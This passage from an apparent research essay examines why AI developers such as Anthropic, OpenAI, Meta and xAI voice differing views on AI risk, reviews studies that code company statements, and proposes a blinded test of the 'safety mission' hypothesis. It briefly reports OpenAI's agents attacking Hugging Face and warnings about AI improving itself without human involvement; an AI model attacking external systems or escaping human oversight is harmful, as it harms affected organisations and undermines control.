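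Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, sees a habit of changing positions. Zuckerberg began 2018 by promising to clean up abuse on Facebook, and in 2019 he argued that the greater threat was platforms deciding what people could say. Meta's message may change easily because Zuckerberg controls the company and changes his mind. Microsoft's message also changed, from Nadella's lack of worry to Suleyman's red line in about two and a half years, though Microsoft has no controlling owner.

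Musk and Altman are the best cases for sincere belief. Musk was warning about AI nine years before he founded xAI, and Altman first did so ten months before OpenAI existed. LeCun continued his denials after leaving Meta. Belief therefore explains all three men's answers to the first question better than their companies' interests do. This is harder to say of the later questions, because Musk and Altman were already starting or running AI companies when they began to say how to make AI safe.

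The marketing explanation fits the wider industry badly. Obsolete points out that if warnings of extinction helped sell AI, the heads of the largest technology companies should have been repeating them, and in late 2024 Musk was the only one who did. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has probably profited from AI as much as anyone, compared it to a microwave oven. Zuckerberg seems to have thought that fear was bad for business. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Obsolete cites, describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

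AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* avoids this problem with a version of the theory in which developers benefit from light regulation rather than sales. It notes that earlier American and European policy documents on AI risk never mentioned societal collapse. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and then praised the American companies' voluntary rules. This version may fit 2023 quite well, but it doesn't fit July 2026, when Amodei asked for "mandatory safety testing," as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports, unless he expected the tests to hurt his competitors more than Anthropic.

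Which government regulates a developer doesn't fully explain what the developer says either. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all work under Beijing's rules, but only Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement against superintelligence. Law is a better explanation of what developers write in their documents, since xAI and DeepSeek define loss of control in nearly the same words as the European code.

None of these explanations accounts for the timing of the alarm in 2026. In June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). OpenAI then joined its call for an international watchdog (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for a slower pace in September, Suleyman and Wang sharpened their warnings in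 November, and DeepSeek published its policy in December. These companies have different missions, owners and governments, but they all moved in the same direction within about six months.

The simplest explanation is that developers were responding to the same facts. Models had improved quickly, AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A mission that stayed the same all year can't explain the change in what they said. It might still explain why people who saw the same facts reached different conclusions. Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown, while Zuckerberg said the market would take care of it. But Musk sided with Amodei, even though his company has at most a partial safety mission.

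### What nine companies can show

On a generous reading, the table shows roughly that all three companies with a safety mission and two of the other six say alignment is hard but solvable. Microsoft and Meta could count as the two, Microsoft because Suleyman thinks narrow systems are manageable and Meta because Zuckerberg expects competition to produce alignment.

There are 126 ways to choose five companies from nine, and 15 of them include all three companies with a safety mission, because the other two places can go to any two of the remaining six. So even if mission had no influence, this pattern would appear by chance about 12% of the time, too often for most researchers to call it evidence of an effect.

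The result also depends heavily on how one reads a few ambiguous statements:

| Companies without a safety mission counted as saying "hard but solvable" | Chance of the three others all being included |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 84, about 1% |
| One | 6 in 126, about 5% |
| Two | 15 in 126, about 12% |
| Three | 20 in 84, about 24% |

Someone who thinks Suleyman and Zuckerberg are saying something quite different from Amodei gets 1%, while someone who counts both, and adds Musk for his 2023 plan, gets 24%. Whoever decides whom to count already knows which company each statement came from, and probably knows which answer would help the hypothesis.

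These figures also assume that the companies are independent, but they aren't, because founders and staff have moved between them. If Anthropic and OpenAI count as a single case, there are eight cases, four of which say "hard but solvable," and the 12% becomes 21%. If all three companies with a safety mission count as one case, the 12% becomes 43%. That is too high, because the three companies disagree about a good deal, but 12% is clearly too low.

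Their leaders and employees also take part in the same debates. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatures on the July open letter made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), lists 1,134 people, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The first three companies account for 93% of the signatures. A safety mission may attract worried employees, or people may have passed the letter to their friends. Comparing the rates at which employees signed would require knowing how many people work on AI at each company. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist among the signatories, and notes that they don't all agree with one another.

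Leaders also endorse one another's proposals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Jack Clark praised a plan for outside testing in July, he wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" on having third parties test AI systems. Yank-Jacobs reports that Zuckerberg wrote the White House accord, which his rivals then signed, so the accord is closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

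### Studies that code company statements

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people talk about AI, notes that large-scale research on this is still fairly rare. A few researchers have systematically analyzed companies' statements, but none set out to test whether a safety mission explains how those statements differ.

De, Lima and Zou (*What is Safety?*, 2026) studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, such as "harm" and "trust," took the top 25 results and coded what remained after removing irrelevant pages. They found that the companies divide responsibility for safety among themselves, users and governments but seldom specify who would be accountable for actual harm. The companies also present safety as a process that nobody can finish before releasing a product. This view resembles "hard but solvable,"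 and it would suit a company that wants to keep building.

All three companies have a safety mission, so the study can't show whether developers without one talk differently. De and colleagues considered Microsoft but dropped it because most of its documents were written for business customers. They also looked for ways that texts support the power of those who wrote them, so they were always likely to find self-interest.

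Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, followed one company over time. They analyzed 454 OpenAI documents from December 2015 to July 2025 and counted key terms on the company's website:

| Term | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "alignment" | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| "safe" or "safety" | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| "risk" | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |

OpenAI published more as it grew, so the ratios between word counts are more informative than the totals. In 2022, "alignment" appeared almost as often as "safe" or "safety." In 2024, the safety words appeared about 17 times as often as "alignment." ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and OpenAI soon had hundreds of millions of users to reassure about many kinds of harm. Its vocabulary changed a lot while its mission stayed the same, which favors explanations based on products and customers.

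Word counts are a crude measure of what a company claims. Mentions of "alignment" fell by a third in 2023, even though OpenAI announced its superalignment team that year.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, coded the arguments, sentence by sentence, in 14 texts by seven executives and investors, and scored each text on how far it treats technology as the best answer to society's problems. The score is the sum of the weighted codes for that view per 1,000 words, minus the codes against it.

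Having a safety mission doesn't explain the differences in the results. A 2024 essay by Altman showed strong faith in technology, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were an outlier in the other direction. A 2024 text by Suleyman also leaned against. Amodei's own *Machines of Loving Grace*, from 2024, is much more hopeful than his 2023 remarks. But faith in technology is not the same as a belief about alignment. The study also covered only written texts of at least 750 words, which excluded Musk and Hassabis, who mostly speak in interviews or short posts.

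The largest of these studies, by Saeri and colleagues, covered 200 companies and compared the risks they mentioned with the judgment of 272 experts. The risks that experts thought most severe were no more likely to appear in company documents (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). Companies that experts held most responsible for a risk weren't more likely to mention it either. This suggests that what companies disclose depends on something other than how severe a risk is. But the sample didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

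*Why They Disagree* (2025) extracted the arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast. It found that people disagree mainly about causes and predictions and much less about morality. It does not address why speakers argue as they do, which is the question here. Still, if the disagreement is mostly about predictions, researchers can record what each person predicts and check later whether the prediction changed when the person changed jobs.

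### A better test

For a better test, researchers would decide in advance which statements to collect. For each developer, they would gather and date all official documents and every public statement about advanced AI by the chief executive, the head of AI and the chief scientist. They would have to include statements that never mention loss of control, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a developer had been silent on the subject or the search had missed something. The sample would also need companies both with and without a safety mission. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* did something similar with American annual filings, sampling the ten largest technology firms and 20 companies chosen at random.

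The researchers would then hide who was speaking. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) provides a partial model, because it replaced interviewees' names and made their employers generic before anyone coded the transcripts. Public statements are harder to disguise. The researchers would also have to remove dates and slogans, since "Race to the Top" identifies Anthropic and "personal superintelligence" identifies Meta. To test the disguise, coders could guess the speaker of each passage, and it would have failed if they were right much more often than one time in nine.

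At least two coders would separately answer the four questions for each passage, with "silent" and "redefines the question" among the options. They would also need a rule for empty language. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) has a good one, which treats a sentence as boilerplate if it would fit equally well in any other company's report. The interview study used Claude for part of its coding, but that would be awkward here because Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study. Researchers should use human coders, or models from several developers.

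Coders will sometimes agree by luck. If *p* is how often they agree and *c* how often they would agree by chance, the usual correction is

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

If two coders agree on 80% of passages when chance would give 50%, their chance-corrected agreement is 0.6, which is only moderate. If careful people can't agree on whether Suleyman thinks alignment is solvable, calculations based on his answer are not very reliable.

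The main comparison would be between how one company's statements shifted after a change there and how statements shifted over the same period at companies where nothing changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of Meta's passages treating loss of control as real rose from 10% before its 2025 reorganization to 50% afterward, while the share at other companies rose from 40% to 60%. Of Meta's 40-point rise, 20 points would match the rise elsewhere, leaving 20 for the reorganization to explain. Subtracting the general rise matters a great deal for 2026, when nearly everyone became more alarmed.

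Changes of leader, owner or employer can help test why developers say what they do. If leaders' beliefs explain a company's statements, a new leader should change the message even when the mission stays the same. Hassabis's departure from Google in August 2026 makes it possible to check this. If owners matter, xAI's statements should have shifted after SpaceX bought it in February 2026. People who change jobs keep their beliefs but face new incentives, so comparing their statements before and after can help separate the two. LeCun said the same things after he left Meta, which suggests that his statements reflected his beliefs rather than Meta's incentives.

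Each event counts as a case, so the test can include more than nine. With six events, a prediction no better than a coin toss would be right about all six one time in 64, and about at least five of them roughly 11% of the time. Researchers would therefore want more than six events, spread over several years so that they don't all fall within the same period of alarm.

A change of mission is the most important event for testing the coupling hypothesis, and the rarest. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay comes close, because it was the first time he argued that the world would be safer with Meta at the frontier. If the hypothesis is right, Meta's leaders should then have moved toward calling alignment hard but solvable. Wang's warning three months later is early evidence against the hypothesis.
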